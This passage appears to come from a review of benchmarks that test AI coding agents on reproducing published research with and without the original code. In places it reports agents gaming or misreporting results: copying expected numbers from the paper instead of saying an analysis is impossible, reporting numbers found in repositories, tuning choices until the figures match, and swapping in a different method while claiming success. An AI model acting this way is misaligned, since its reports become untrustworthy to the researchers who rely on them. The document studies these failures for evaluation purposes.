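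The description of the model matters too, but mainly for the looser standard of getting a number's direction and stars right. Including the description raised Claude Code's success rate on that standard from 68.6% to 92.5% and Codex's from 77.8% to 97.8%. Claude Code matched less than 1% of the numbers exactly, with or without the description.

### Why the exact numbers were so hard to get

Alizadeh and colleagues traced most of the persistent errors they examined to choices that neither the article nor its supplement explains. In one survey, for example, an income of 999,996 means the person didn't answer, and an analyst has to decide how to handle those respondents. The article also doesn't specify which country served as the reference for the others. An agent's sample could differ by up to about 1,000 respondents depending on how it interpreted such points.

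The authors' code settles all of these questions, so in this experiment it gave the agents information missing from the article as well as saving them work. A better programmer working from the same article would face the same choices and could miss the published numbers even after making reasonable ones.

Alizadeh and colleagues even gave the agents without code some help that a reader of the article wouldn't have: the names of the relevant columns in the survey files, a way to match the country codes, and immigration figures already shifted by one year, as the analysis required.

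The 39.4% for Codex is an average of very uneven runs. Two runs reproduced at least 95.8% of the numbers, while others reproduced almost none. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the successful runs imitated Stata, the statistics program the original authors used, and its way of rounding. The agent could also see the published tables, so it may have adjusted its choices until the numbers agreed. When Codex had only the methods, it matched 1.1% exactly. There were few runs, and the paper gives their number as ten in one place and five in another.

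One article can't show how large the gap usually is, and even the perfect score with code isn't typical. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, a companion study, gave agents the code for 54 papers and set them 221 tasks. Claude Code got 93.4% right and Codex 62.1%. Neither did noticeably better on papers published before its training data ended, which suggests that they didn't succeed mainly by remembering the results.

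In *ReplicatorBench*, Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to a larger set of 39 studies from the social and behavioural sciences, each in an easy setting with code and a hard one without. In both settings, the agent works with new data and must decide whether the original claim holds up. They found that agents were good at designing and running the analyses but struggled to find new data themselves.

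Nguyen and colleagues mark that final decision loosely, counting it as correct if it matches the verdict of human researchers, who checked whether the effect was statistically significant and in the same direction as before. The claim held up in 20 of the 39 studies, so an agent that always answered "yes" would be right 51% of the time. They also mark many intermediate steps, which makes it harder to score well by guessing.

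### The effect of the tolerance in RECLAIM

RECLAIM's gap also shrinks when partial success earns credit. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate was about 70% lower in the Reimplement tier than in the Run tier, but its average audit score was only 12% lower (4.64 compared with 5.29). Without code, it often made partial progress but failed to match the result. Across the four agents, the most common failure in the Reimplement tier was writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

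The audit scale slightly favors the tier with code, though. An agent that runs the authors' pipeline and narrowly misses the target can get a 7, while one that has to reconstruct the evaluation, runs all of it and gets a different result may get only a 5. The average scores may therefore overstate how much worse the agents' work was without code.

As with SharpZO, a tolerance can be too loose to reveal a missing idea, even when the agent has the code. One Run paper introduces LayerNorm Scaling, a change to how a language model scales the signals passing through its layers. The target is a perplexity of 25.76. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Because of a naming error, the released program never applied the new method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the error by comparing the program with an older version in the paper's supplement, fixed it, and got a perplexity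 of 24.93.

For comparison, the agent also trained a model without LayerNorm Scaling. That model scored 25.07, also within 5% of the target. An agent could therefore have left out the paper's entire contribution and still matched the target.

### Beating the original model without its code

In the studies so far, having the code could only help, but in an October 2026 experiment, an agent that had only the paper seems to have done better than the original code. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) examines whether developers of biological AI tools can stop others from rebuilding them by keeping the code private. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

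One of their tasks is to rebuild ProteinMPNN, a 2022 model that designs proteins. It takes the three-dimensional shape of a protein chain's backbone and proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape. The agent gets the original training data, 12 hours on an A10 GPU, and either the paper or just its abstract. It can't use the web except to install software packages.

The main measure is sequence recovery, the share of positions at which the proposed amino acid matches the natural protein. Random guessing would score about 5%. On 1,000 proteins that the agents never saw, the released ProteinMPNN model scored 50.9%. The table gives each agent's result as a percentage of that score, averaged over three attempts.

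| Agent (2026) | With the abstract | With the full paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% | 109.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% | 76.7% |

Claude Opus 5 beat the released model in all three attempts with the paper. Its best attempt reached 112.5%, or a sequence recovery of about 57%. When Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran the original training code for 12 hours on the same type of GPU, it reached only 89% of the published performance. Three of the four agents with the paper averaged at least 89%.

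This doesn't show that agents are better off without the code. The researchers ran the original program without adapting its settings to the short training time. An agent with the code could have adapted them, or combined the program with its own ideas. Nobody tested an agent that had the code, so the experiment has no rerunning task to compare with.

The agents may also have remembered ProteinMPNN's code, which has been public for years and which many people have reimplemented. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the records of the agents' work for details they could not have learned from the materials supplied. It flagged 17 of the 24 attempts, seven as clear cases of recall and ten as suggestive. When Claude Opus 5 had only the abstract, an average of 6.3% of its code was in passages identical to the original. Sonnet 4.6 is weaker than the agents and may have made mistakes, and neither check can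 measure how much the agents' memory improved their scores.

Even without these doubts, a higher score wouldn't prove that the agent had reproduced ProteinMPNN. The instructions asked agents to maximize sequence recovery with any design they liked, and even agents given the paper didn't have to follow its method. Muthupandiyan and colleagues attribute the scores above 100% to agents concentrating on this one measure, and they don't claim that the new models are better overall. Allowing any design suits their purpose, because someone who wants a working copy of a tool may not care how it works inside.

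When the goal is to check the paper's claims, a score can be too high as well as too low. Under RECLAIM's default tolerance of 5%, all three of Claude Opus 5's attempts with the paper would fail because they scored too high, and the original code's 12-hour run would fail because it scored too low. Only two of the 12 attempts by agents with the paper would pass, both by Kimi K3.

SharpZO shows why the method can matter more than the score. It is meant for devices that can't compute gradients. An agent with a powerful GPU could ignore that restriction, train with gradients, and perhaps get more than 79.42% on EuroSAT, but that result wouldn't show whether SharpZO works.

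## The skills each kind of task exercises

A single weakness can make an agent fail, so records of failed runs are good evidence of which skills a task needs. CORE-Bench v1.1 provides the most detailed records for rerunning code. For work without the authors' code, the best records come from RECLAIM and a study of 48 social science papers. The table shows how much each kind of task depends on nine skills.

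| Skill | Rerunning | Reimplementation |
|---|---|---|
| Installing old software | A lot, because the authors' code dictates the versions | Less, because the agent can often choose versions that work |
| Finding the right script | A lot | Not at all |
| Debugging | Mostly other people's code | Mostly the agent's own code |
| Picking the right number from the output | A lot | Less, because the agent decides what its program prints |
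| Understanding a method from prose | A little | A lot |
| Supplying details the paper omits | Rarely | A lot |
| Designing a codebase | Not at all | A lot |
| Planning compute | Only for long experiments | Usually |
| Checking the work against the paper | Somewhat | A lot |

### Why 56 reruns failed

Nadgir and colleagues examined 390 runs on CORE-Bench v1.1 by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in four scaffolds. The agents failed 56 times, and GPT-5.5 sorted the failures by cause.

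| Cause | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong metric or calculation | 14 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Ran out of time on repeated fixes | 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 14 |
| Gave up without an answer | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Could not install the software | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Fell back on reading a figure or searching the web | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Ran out of time on a slow program | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
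| Wrong precision or rounding | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong answer format | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All failures | 26 | 20 | 7 | 3 | 56 |

The causes differ a lot between scaffolds. GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent accounts for 19 of the 56 failures, so the table partly reflects one bad pairing. The categories also overlap. An agent that spends all its time trying to install a package can be counted under "ran out of time", so the six installation failures understate how much trouble old software caused.

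### Installing old software and finding the right script

Installing software includes working out which packages a task actually needs. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent has to recover a result about political news sharing from a figure. Opus 4.6 in OpenCode tried to compile a package that the figure didn't need and ran out of time. Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent copied the relevant script, disabled the lines that loaded unavailable packages, ran only the code the figure required, and passed.

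Even when code runs, the wrong software versions can change the result. The answer to another CORE-Bench question depended on whether an agent used Python 3.12 with recent libraries or Python 3.6, the version used in the original runs. An installation can also go wrong without producing an error message. In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues describe how installing the code for Toto, a forecasting model, replaced the GPU version of PyTorch with a CPU-only one. Muse Spark 1.2 noticed because it checked right after the installation whether PyTorch could use the GPU. It then got an error score of 0.6166, compared with 0.617 in the original paper.

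Agents can fail even at finding the right script. GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent failed a task about heart measurements because its search stopped one folder short of the script. It then took its answer from an unrelated notebook that used different data. Sometimes the agent also needs the right version of the repository. The current code for TabDPT, a model for data in tables, loads a newer model than the one in the paper, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash went back to an older release.

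People seem to value this help. In the randomised study by Nadgir and colleagues, evaluators said the agent was useful for setting up the software in all 25 assisted sessions and for identifying the main scripts in 20 of them.

### Debugging other people's code

Some bugs in released code don't cause a crash or an error message, and an agent can only find them by comparing the code with the paper. TAMI, a method for predicting links in networks that change over time, has a parameter called gamma, which the paper sets to 0.9. The released training script accepts a value for gamma but never passes it to the part of the model that uses it, so the model trains with a default of 0.5. Muse Spark 1.2 found and fixed the bug. Its five training runs averaged 98.90 on the paper's metric, against a target of 98.89.

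So rerunning code can require some understanding of the method, though much less than reimplementing it does. The agent had to recognise that one value was wrong, but the rest of the method was already in the code.

Agents may be better than people at this kind of work. In the randomised study, the agent and an unaided evaluator ran into the same kind of obstacle on the same paper 39 times. The agent recovered more fully in 11 cases, the evaluator in six, and they tied in the other 22.

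### Repairing the code or rewriting it

When the authors' code doesn't work, an agent can fix the specific problem or write a replacement. On CORE-Bench v1.1, Nadgir and colleagues found that 95.2% of runs with a targeted fix succeeded (256 of 269), compared with 67.8% of runs where the agent rewrote the code (40 of 59).

One capsule, for example, combines several kinds of data about drugs, and the agent has to report how well the combination performs. All three runs below used Claude Opus 4.5.

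| Scaffold | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Resolved the version conflicts one by one, patched the authors' code for a newer version of R and ran all of it | Pass |
| CORE-Agent | Could not load a package that needs Java, so it wrote a simpler calculation that skipped the data preparation | Fail |
| Claude Code | Could not compile a package, so it wrote its own version with different data preparation | Fail |

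Both rewrites left out a step that mattered to the result. The authors' code contains many such steps, and an agent that replaces that code has to get each of them right, as it would in a reimplementation task.

But the gap between 95.2% and 67.8% doesn't show how much rewriting lowers an agent's chances. Agents often rewrite code because they are already stuck, as in both failed runs above. If an agent tries several fixes that fail and then writes its own version, the run may still count as a failed rewrite. The targeted-fix group consists of runs where the agent found the cause of the problem, which is a large part of solving it.

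Codex CLI used targeted fixes 82% of the time and CORE-Agent only 49%, so comparing fixes with rewrites also partly compares the two scaffolds. Nadgir and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 26 capsules where agents had tried both approaches, and got 96% for targeted fixes and 68% for rewrites. This rules out the possibility that rewrites only looked worse because they happened on harder capsules, but differences between the agents, or in how stuck they were, could still explain the gap. A cleaner test would stop the same agent at the same error many times and randomly tell it to repair or rewrite.

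### Picking the right number from the output

Reporting or calculating the wrong quantity was the most common cause of failure on CORE-Bench v1.1. In the drug task, GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent calculated all four scores in the benchmark but reported the score for a single kind of data instead of the score for the combination. It made the same mistake in Codex CLI at high reasoning effort. By that point, it had already got the software working and run the analysis.

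Agents also fail when they take answers from figures, but mostly when they do so as a last resort. Opus 4.5 answered by looking at a figure in 62% of its runs in CORE-Agent and only 3% in Claude Code. Agents that read a figure passed 93% of the time when the authors' code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when they had abandoned the code or given up on the task.

In one RECLAIM run, Qwen3.6-27B understood a bug but still reported the wrong number. The paper being reproduced introduces a method for planning short delivery routes, and the target was an error of 3.25% with an option called MVDF switched off. The authors' script has a bug that treats the setting "False" as "True", so MVDF stayed on. Qwen3.6-27B ran the script with both settings, got 2.86% each time and worked out why. It then reported 2.86% as the result with MVDF off, although the paper gives that figure for MVDF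 on.

An agent that writes its own program can tell what each number in the output is meant to measure, but it still has to make sure that the numbers reported in the paper measure the same thing.

### What goes wrong when the code is missing

Salunkhe and colleagues used a language model to give each RECLAIM run one main label. The table combines the two tiers in which the original authors released code (Run and Retrain) and compares them with the Reimplement tier.

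| Label | With code (268 runs) | Without code (132 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 59 (22%) | 13 (10%) |
| Right experiment, but the result missed the target | 61 (23%) | 15 (11%) |
| Wrote the method, or part of it, without checking it | 25 (9%) | 38 (29%) |
| Ran a different experiment | 22 (8%) | 24 (18%) |
| Used the wrong model, dataset or scale | 27 (10%) | 11 (8%) |
| Never started the experiment | 3 (1%) | 10 (8%) |
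| Copied a number shipped with the code | 9 (3%) | 0 |
| Software failure, no number produced, or no label | 62 (23%) | 21 (16%) |

Agents that failed when given a paper's code had often run the right experiment but missed the target. When they had no code, they had more often run a different experiment or written something they never checked. For one paper attempted without code, the target concerned one of several methods for finding circuits inside language models. DeepSeek-V4-Flashச chose a different method because it was "the cleanest to implement", and never measured the one the target concerned.

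The label for copied numbers covers runs where an agent gets a result that misses the target, finds a better one in the repository and reports that instead. Agents without code have no repository to copy from, so their zero doesn't show that they are more honest. They can still copy from the paper, and Kohler and colleagues hid the papers' results after finding that agents often did this in early versions of the experiment.

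The labels are rough. Each run gets only one, 28 runs have none, and a language model chose them.

### Understanding the method and supplying missing details

The authors' code contains many small choices that the paper leaves out. An agent that has only the paper must work them out or guess, so underspecification is mainly a problem for reimplementation.

Kohler and colleagues tried to separate such omissions from the agents' own mistakes. They used 48 papers in economics and political science whose results human checkers had already reproduced with the original code and data. In April 2026, they reported results for seven combinations of four models and four scaffolds.

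A language model first turned each paper into a description of its methods and a set of empty results tables. The agents received these and the original data, and had to write Python programs that filled in the tables. They never saw the papers, their results or their code, which was mostly written in the statistics languages Stata and R.

The best combination, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, got the direction of the effect right in 91% of the estimates it produced. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. More than 80% of the agent's estimates also fell within 1.96 standard errors of the original, the usual margin of statistical uncertainty. These figures leave out the 14% of estimates it didn't produce.

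When results didn't match, GPT-5.4 compared the original code with the agent's program to find the source of each difference. The most common source was the paper, which had left something out or contradicted its own code. Agents' mistakes came second, though they made up a much smaller share for the strongest agents. Most of the other differences it could trace came from missing data or errors in the methods descriptions.

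The ranking is only a rough guide. People checked a sample of 53 differences and agreed that 49 were real. Of those 49, they confirmed the stated source for only 33, were unsure about ten and disagreed with six. The share of differences attributed to agents also changed when Claude traced the sources. The study also only partly tests reading, because another model had already picked the methods out of the paper.

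Still, the individual cases show what kinds of details were missing:

- One paper didn't say which code stood for Democrats in its data. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code assumed it was 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode assumed 200, which was correct.
- In another, Opus 4.6 took the codes A1 and A2 to mean support for Democrats, but the right ones were A4 and A5. GPT-5.4 got this right too.
- A third reported an F-statistic, a number used in statistical tests, without specifying which version. Opus 4.6 used a ready-made function that calculates a different version. GPT-5.4 worked out the version that the authors' Stata program produces and rebuilt it by hand.

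Kohler and colleagues attribute errors like these to the paper, but a better agent makes fewer of them because it guesses correctly more often. Guessing correctly in the third case requires knowing how economists use Stata. In the first two, an agent might find clues in the data or just be lucky.

If a paper leaves five independent choices open and an agent has an 80% chance of guessing each one correctly, it will get all five right only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of the time. The same agent may also guess differently on each run. When Kohler and colleagues repeated runs on 20 papers, estimates from different runs were more than 1.96 standard errors apart in 25% to 32% of comparisons.

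### Recovering what machine learning papers leave out

Machine learning papers have the same problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built a system called PaperRepro to recover the missing details. They divide what authors leave unwritten into three kinds and have a separate step for each:

1. Authors skip details that readers can find in earlier work. PaperRepro looks at cited papers with public code and decides which components it can reuse, which it must adapt and which it has to write.
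2. Some know-how comes only from practice, such as recognising from a training log that something is wrong. PaperRepro runs its code, compares the results with the paper's and revises the code repeatedly.
3. A research field has habits that nobody writes down, such as typical settings and training tricks. PaperRepro practises on 191 other papers, groups similar ones and records what worked in each group.

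Li and colleagues tested the system on 40 papers about recommendation systems, time series and learning from networks. They measured how far its results were from those of the authors' code. If the authors' code scores $P$ and the agent's code scores $\hat{P}$, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{|P-\hat{P}|}{\max(P,\hat{P})}\times 100\%$$

For example, the gap between 80% and 76% accuracy is 5%. Code that doesn't run counts as a gap of 100%.

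With Claude Opus 4.5, PaperRepro had an average gap of 10.04%, and AutoReproduce, the best of five other systems, had 34.72%. Li and colleagues then removed one part of PaperRepro at a time.

| Version | Gap, recommendation systems | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without deciding what to reuse or adapt | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without the field's habits | 36.9% | 38.7% |
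| Without choosing the most relevant cited papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Without running and revising the code | 49.6% | 52.3% |
| AutoReproduce, for comparison | 33.2% | 36.5% |

Without the habits it had learned from practice, PaperRepro did slightly worse than AutoReproduce, so much of its lead seems to come from practising on 191 papers from the same fields, which the other systems had not done. This fits the idea that missing knowledge is a large part of the problem, since the model was the same throughout.

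The table doesn't show how much each kind of knowledge contributes. Running and revising code also fixes ordinary bugs, and since code that crashes counts as a gap of 100%, removing this step was bound to increase the average gap a lot. PaperRepro could also compare its results with the paper's, so it may sometimes have adjusted its code until the numbers agreed without finding out what the authors did. However, experts rated its code as closer to the papers than AutoReproduce's, with average scores of 8.49 and 6.23 out of 10.

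### Designing a codebase

An agent that reruns code already has the authors' files and structure, while one that starts from the paper has to decide how to divide the work into components and how they fit together. The programs can be large; the original code for the social science papers averaged 5,599 lines.

There is little direct evidence on how well agents design code. Neither the CORE-Bench causes of failure nor the RECLAIM labels include poor design, which would be hard to distinguish from other bugs. Kohler and colleagues avoided most of the design problem by asking for a separate script for each table.

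As with ReproAgent, much of PaperRepro's work was choosing and combining existing parts. In its first drafts for recommendation systems, 34.6% of the code came unchanged from related papers, 37.2% was adapted, and 28.2% was new. For time series, 22.5% was new. The choice of parts can matter. For a recommendation method called PGL, one related paper provided a fixed network linking similar products, and another provided one that changes during training. PaperRepro chose the fixed network, as in the original PGL.

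### Planning compute

CORE-Bench requires little planning because it includes only code that finishes within 45 minutes. A longer experiment requires planning whether or not the agent has the authors' code. In RECLAIM, the agent decides how many GPUs to reserve and for how long, and reserved GPUs use up its budget even when idle.

The agents' usual mistake was to use too little of their computing budget. Failed attempts used 29% of it on average. MiniMax-M2.7, for example, ran the authors' code for a reasoning method called SemCoT and got 39% accuracy, where the paper reports about 46%. It considered a second run on the full test set, which might not have helped but would have taken only about two of its remaining 31 hours. It reported the 39% instead.

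The clearest planning failures are the 13 runs in which an agent read, downloaded and prepared things but never started the experiment. Ten of these runs were for papers without code, where the agent had to build the method before it could run anything and so had more chances to get stuck in preparation.

### Checking one's own work against the paper

Papers usually report more numbers than the one an agent has to reproduce, and the agent can use the others to test its code. For a paper on image classification without released code, MiniMax-M2.7 first built the paper's simplest baseline. It scored 54.21%, while the paper reports 61.4%, a clear sign of a mistake in the code the baseline shared with the full method, such as the data loading or training. The agent noted both numbers and carried on. Its version of the full method reached 40.82%, against a target of 65.9%.

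RECLAIM's label for unchecked methods covers this problem and applies to 63 of the 400 runs, 38 of them without code. The problem is less common among stronger agents. The two weakest, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7, had 43 such runs, and the two strongest had 20. But the stronger agents were no less likely to use the wrong model or dataset, which happened in 17 runs for the two weakest and 21 for the two strongest.

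The label doesn't prove that these runs would have succeeded with a check. An agent that skipped its checks but got the right result would still count as having reproduced the paper. A check also helps only if the agent responds sensibly to the problem it finds. For another paper without code, Muse Spark 1.2 tested its interpretation of the paper's training rule and got 11.8% accuracy after two rounds of training, while a standard method got 83.26%. Either the agent had misunderstood the rule or the paper had described it badly. The agent used the standard method, reached 89.26% and reported that it had beaten the target of 79.01%. It scored zero because it had tested a different method from the paper's.

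Agents that rerun code need this skill when they replace part of it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was evaluating CQ-DINO, a model that finds objects in pictures, when the authors' scoring program ran out of memory. The agent wrote a version that worked in smaller pieces and tested it on 3,000 images, where it gave exactly the same results as the original. On the full set, it gave a score of 46.3%, the same as the paper's. The agent still failed the task, because it had evaluated the authors' finished model when the target required training one.

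### Skills that neither task tests

In both kinds of task, the paper's authors have already chosen the question, devised the method and picked the comparisons that test it. The benchmark's designers then usually choose which results the agent should reproduce. An agent could therefore do either task perfectly without being able to decide what to study next.

Kohler and colleagues list harder tasks that give the agent less of this help. An agent might have to find or rebuild missing data, choose a method given only the question, look for flaws in the original analysis, or test the same idea on new data. A few benchmarks cover parts of these tasks. In ReplicatorBench, agents look for new data, and in Replica, they design smaller versions of an experiment.

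Reproduction also comes with a known answer. When agents can see the published number, as in RECLAIM, a result far from it suggests that something is wrong. A researcher with a new result has no published number to check it against and has to decide whether a surprising finding is a discovery or a bug. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI still decide for themselves which of their agents' results to trust.

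## Why scores on the two kinds of task cannot be compared directly

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, a study from June 2026, reports that Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.4% on a set of rerunning tasks from social science. The researchers contrast this with earlier results on "comparable benchmarks", including a top score of 27% on PaperBench, and attribute the gap to the shift from general-purpose agents to agents built for coding.

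Agents have improved a lot, but these two numbers aren't evidence of it, because Claude Code had the papers' original code, while agents on PaperBench had to write their own. The 27% is the partial credit that OpenAI's o1 earned on three papers (26.6%), not the share of papers or results it reproduced. Across all 20 papers, o1 earned 0.0% of the marks for results in its 12-hour runs.

Besides whether the agent is given the paper's code, the two kinds of task differ in what counts as success, whether a perfect score is possible, who grades the answers, how answers can leak, and how much time and help the agent gets. Any of these differences can change the same model's score by ten points or more.

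### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

CORE-Bench uses all-or-nothing scoring and PaperBench gives partial credit, so the same quality of work would score much lower on CORE-Bench. Suppose a paper comes with five questions, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The agent would average 90% with partial credit, but with all-or-nothing scoring it would pass only if all five answers were right, which happens $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time.

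The social science study illustrates this because it scored the same runs both ways. Its benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 questions about 54 papers, or about four per paper.

| Agent (2026) | Questions answered correctly | Papers with every answer correct | Prediction for four independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.4% | 78.0% | $0.934^4 \approx 76\%$ |
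| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 62.1% | 35.8% | $0.621^4 \approx 15\%$ |

The prediction is close for Claude Code but far too low for Codex, because Codex's errors came in clusters. When it couldn't get a paper's code to run, it lost several answers at once, and it produced no answer for 17.8% of the questions. Papers with fewer than four questions also push the real rate above the prediction. No general formula can convert one kind of score into the other, because the conversion depends on how an agent's errors are spread over the papers.

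The difference is larger still for an agent that writes code without running it. Imagine an agent that implements every part of SharpZO correctly, including the mask, but never runs anything and hands in no reproduction script. On the small rubric used earlier to explain PaperBench, it gets full marks for the method (weight 2) and a quarter of the marks for the accuracy on EuroSAT (weight 3), because the code that measures accuracy exists:

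$$\frac{2\cdot 1 + 3\cdot 0.25}{5} = 0.55$$

| Scoring scheme | Score for the same attempt |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, as in CORE-Bench | 0% |
| PaperBench | 55% |
| PaperBench Code-Dev | 100% |
| RECLAIM's audit | 0 or 1 out of 10, not reproduced |

The attempt is hypothetical, but o1 scored similarly on PaperBench, earning 43.3% of the marks for code and none for results.

Applying the same rubric to both kinds of task wouldn't fix this, because a rubric that gives marks for code measures the agent's work only if the agent wrote the code. In a rerunning task, the authors' repository already contains all the required code, so an agent could hand it in unchanged and get the same 55%.

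### Whether full marks are possible

CORE-Bench contains only papers whose code its creators managed to run. In tests by Nadgir and colleagues, one agent solved all 39 tasks in the corrected version, v1.1. So if an agent scores 80% on v1.1, another agent has solved the 20% of tasks it failed.

PaperBench has no comparable guarantee that full marks are attainable. Starace and colleagues checked whether each paper contained enough detail by having GPT-4o read it and then reading it themselves, but they didn't try to reproduce it. They don't expect the original authors' repositories to get full marks, and the best human attempts averaged 41.4% on three papers. The highest attainable score is above that, but unknown.

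Even when the authors' code is available, a score is hard to interpret if the highest achievable score is unknown. By Siegel and colleagues' count, only 18 of the 28 papers with code and data in the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (64%) were fully reproduced. An agent that reproduces 80% of the reproducible papers would score 80% on a benchmark like CORE-Bench, where all the results can be reproduced, but only $0.80 \times 0.64 \approx 51\%$ on a set like those 28 papers.

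### Stored answers and model judges

CORE-Bench marks answers by comparing them with stored outputs. This involves no judgement, but the stored answers and their tolerances can be wrong, and correcting the marking by hand helped to raise Claude Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. PaperBench and RECLAIM use model judges, with reported F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.82 respectively, measured against human graders.

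PaperBench's figure is for marks on single requirements. An average paper has about 416 of these, so one wrong mark barely changes its score. RECLAIM's figure is for the verdict on a whole run, where one wrong mark turns a success into a failure or the reverse.

Random guessing would also score differently on the two tests. It gets 0.49 on PaperBench's test. In RECLAIM, successes are rare, so an auditor that passed 18% of the runs at random would get only about 0.18. Measured against these baselines, RECLAIM's auditor improves on guessing more than PaperBench's judge does.

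For RECLAIM, the F1 score also limits how far the total could be off. It is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{runs passed by both}}{\text{runs passed by the auditor} + \text{runs passed by people}}$$

The auditor passed 73 of the 400 runs, which gives the reported success rate of 18% across all tiers. Its F1 score of 0.82 is possible if human graders passed as few as 51 runs or as many as 105, so the success rate by human standards could be anywhere from 13% to 26%. If the human graders also passed 73, the two agreed on about 60 passes, and their disagreements cancelled out in the total. Salunkhe and colleagues had only one person grade each run, so the human grades also contain errors.

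PaperBench's judge marked about 17% of the test requirements wrongly, but this figure is harder to turn into a margin of error. The judge must wrongly pass far fewer than 17% of failed requirements on weak attempts, because at that rate even a worthless attempt would score around 17%, and o3-mini scored only 2.6% overall in its standard runs. The test used attempts at five papers. Some of these attempts were adapted from the original authors' code, and they were probably better overall than most of what the agents produced, so the judge's error rate on typical agent attempts isn't known.

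The choice of judge matters too. As judges on the same test, GPT-4o scored 0.73 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.59. PaperBench scores from different judges may not be comparable with each other, let alone with CORE-Bench scores.

### How answers leak

An agent can sometimes get an answer without doing the work. In a rerunning task, the number it needs may already be in one of the repository's files, and many of CORE-Bench's shortcuts relied on this. An agent that has the paper may copy the number from there.

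A model may also remember a paper's code or results from its training data, and which of these helps more depends on the task. An agent that already has the authors' code gains little from remembering it, but remembering the published result could give it the answer. In a reimplementation task like PaperBench, remembering the result helps little because evaluators rerun the agent's script, but remembering the code could replace most of the work.

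*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* reports an experiment on whether agents copy answers from the paper being reproduced. Ten of the 221 questions in SocSci-Repro-Bench cannot be answered because necessary data or code is missing, and the correct response is to report that. The researchers tested the agents first with only the code and data, then again with the paper's PDF added.

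| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| All 221 questions, without the PDF | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| All 221 questions, with the PDF | 94.5% | 65.4% |
| The ten impossible questions, without the PDF | 100% | 100% |
| The ten impossible questions, with the PDF | 63.3% | 90.0% |

Claude Code scored 63.3% over three runs of ten questions, which means that 11 of its 30 responses were wrong. The researchers conclude that the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper when they should have reported that the analysis couldn't be done.

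The overall score rose anyway, because only ten questions could expose this behaviour. On the other 211, Claude Code's accuracy went up from about 93% to 96%. Some of that gain may be legitimate, since a paper helps an agent work out which script to run and what the variables mean, but some may come from copying, and the two can't be separated using the score alone.

The wording of the instructions can make the problem worse. In another test with the PDF, the researchers asked the agents to explore defensible alternative analyses and choose results close to the published ones. Codex's overall score rose to 74.1%, but it got only 60% of the impossible questions right. Claude Code got 70%.

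Agents on PaperBench and RECLAIM always get the paper, so they could copy numbers from it. CORE-Bench withholds the paper, so it doesn't need a defence against copying. PaperBench counts only results that the clean run produces, and RECLAIM's auditor gave 55 runs a score of zero for integrity breaches, a category that includes copying a number from the paper. But a defence that depends on a model judge will miss some cases.

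Withholding the paper doesn't prevent every leak, though. The researchers also ran both agents on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench, where the files normally include each paper's title and authors. With those files, both agents answered every question correctly. When the researchers removed the identifying information, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% of questions and 81.0% of papers, and Codex's fell to 76.5% and 69.0%.

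The researchers take this as a sign that the agents had used the names to retrieve answers. That is plausible, but the scores alone don't prove it. After the change, Codex also gave no answer to 16.7% of the questions, up from 0%. Removing the information may have taken away useful context or broken something in the files.

Evaluators can hide a paper's identity in a rerunning task, and this seems to have worked on SocSci-Repro-Bench. From the anonymised files, Claude Code could name the title, authors, journal and year for only 11.1% of the papers, and Codex could do so for none. In a reimplementation task, the agent must read a description of the method, which may be enough to identify the paper even without a title.

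### Time, computing power and scaffolds

The benchmarks also give agents very different amounts of time and computing power, and their main results come from different models.

| | CORE-Bench v1.1 | PaperBench | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 45 minutes per task, or five hours in CORE-Agent | 12 hours with an A10 GPU, then a clean run of up to 12 hours | A GPU budget of up to 96 hours on an H100, and 300 rounds of actions |
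| Scaffold | CORE-Agent, OpenCode, Codex CLI or Claude Code | BasicAgent or IterativeAgent | One simple scaffold for every model |
| Models | GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Muse Spark 1.2, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 |

No model appears in more than one column. Anyone who compares the columns is comparing different models as well as different tasks.

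Giving every agent the same time and spending limits would help, but it wouldn't make the two kinds of task equally demanding. Two hours may be plenty to run a finished program but far too little to write one. A spending limit can also change which agent looks best. On CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60% less, so a tight enough limit would make it look better than GPT-5.4.

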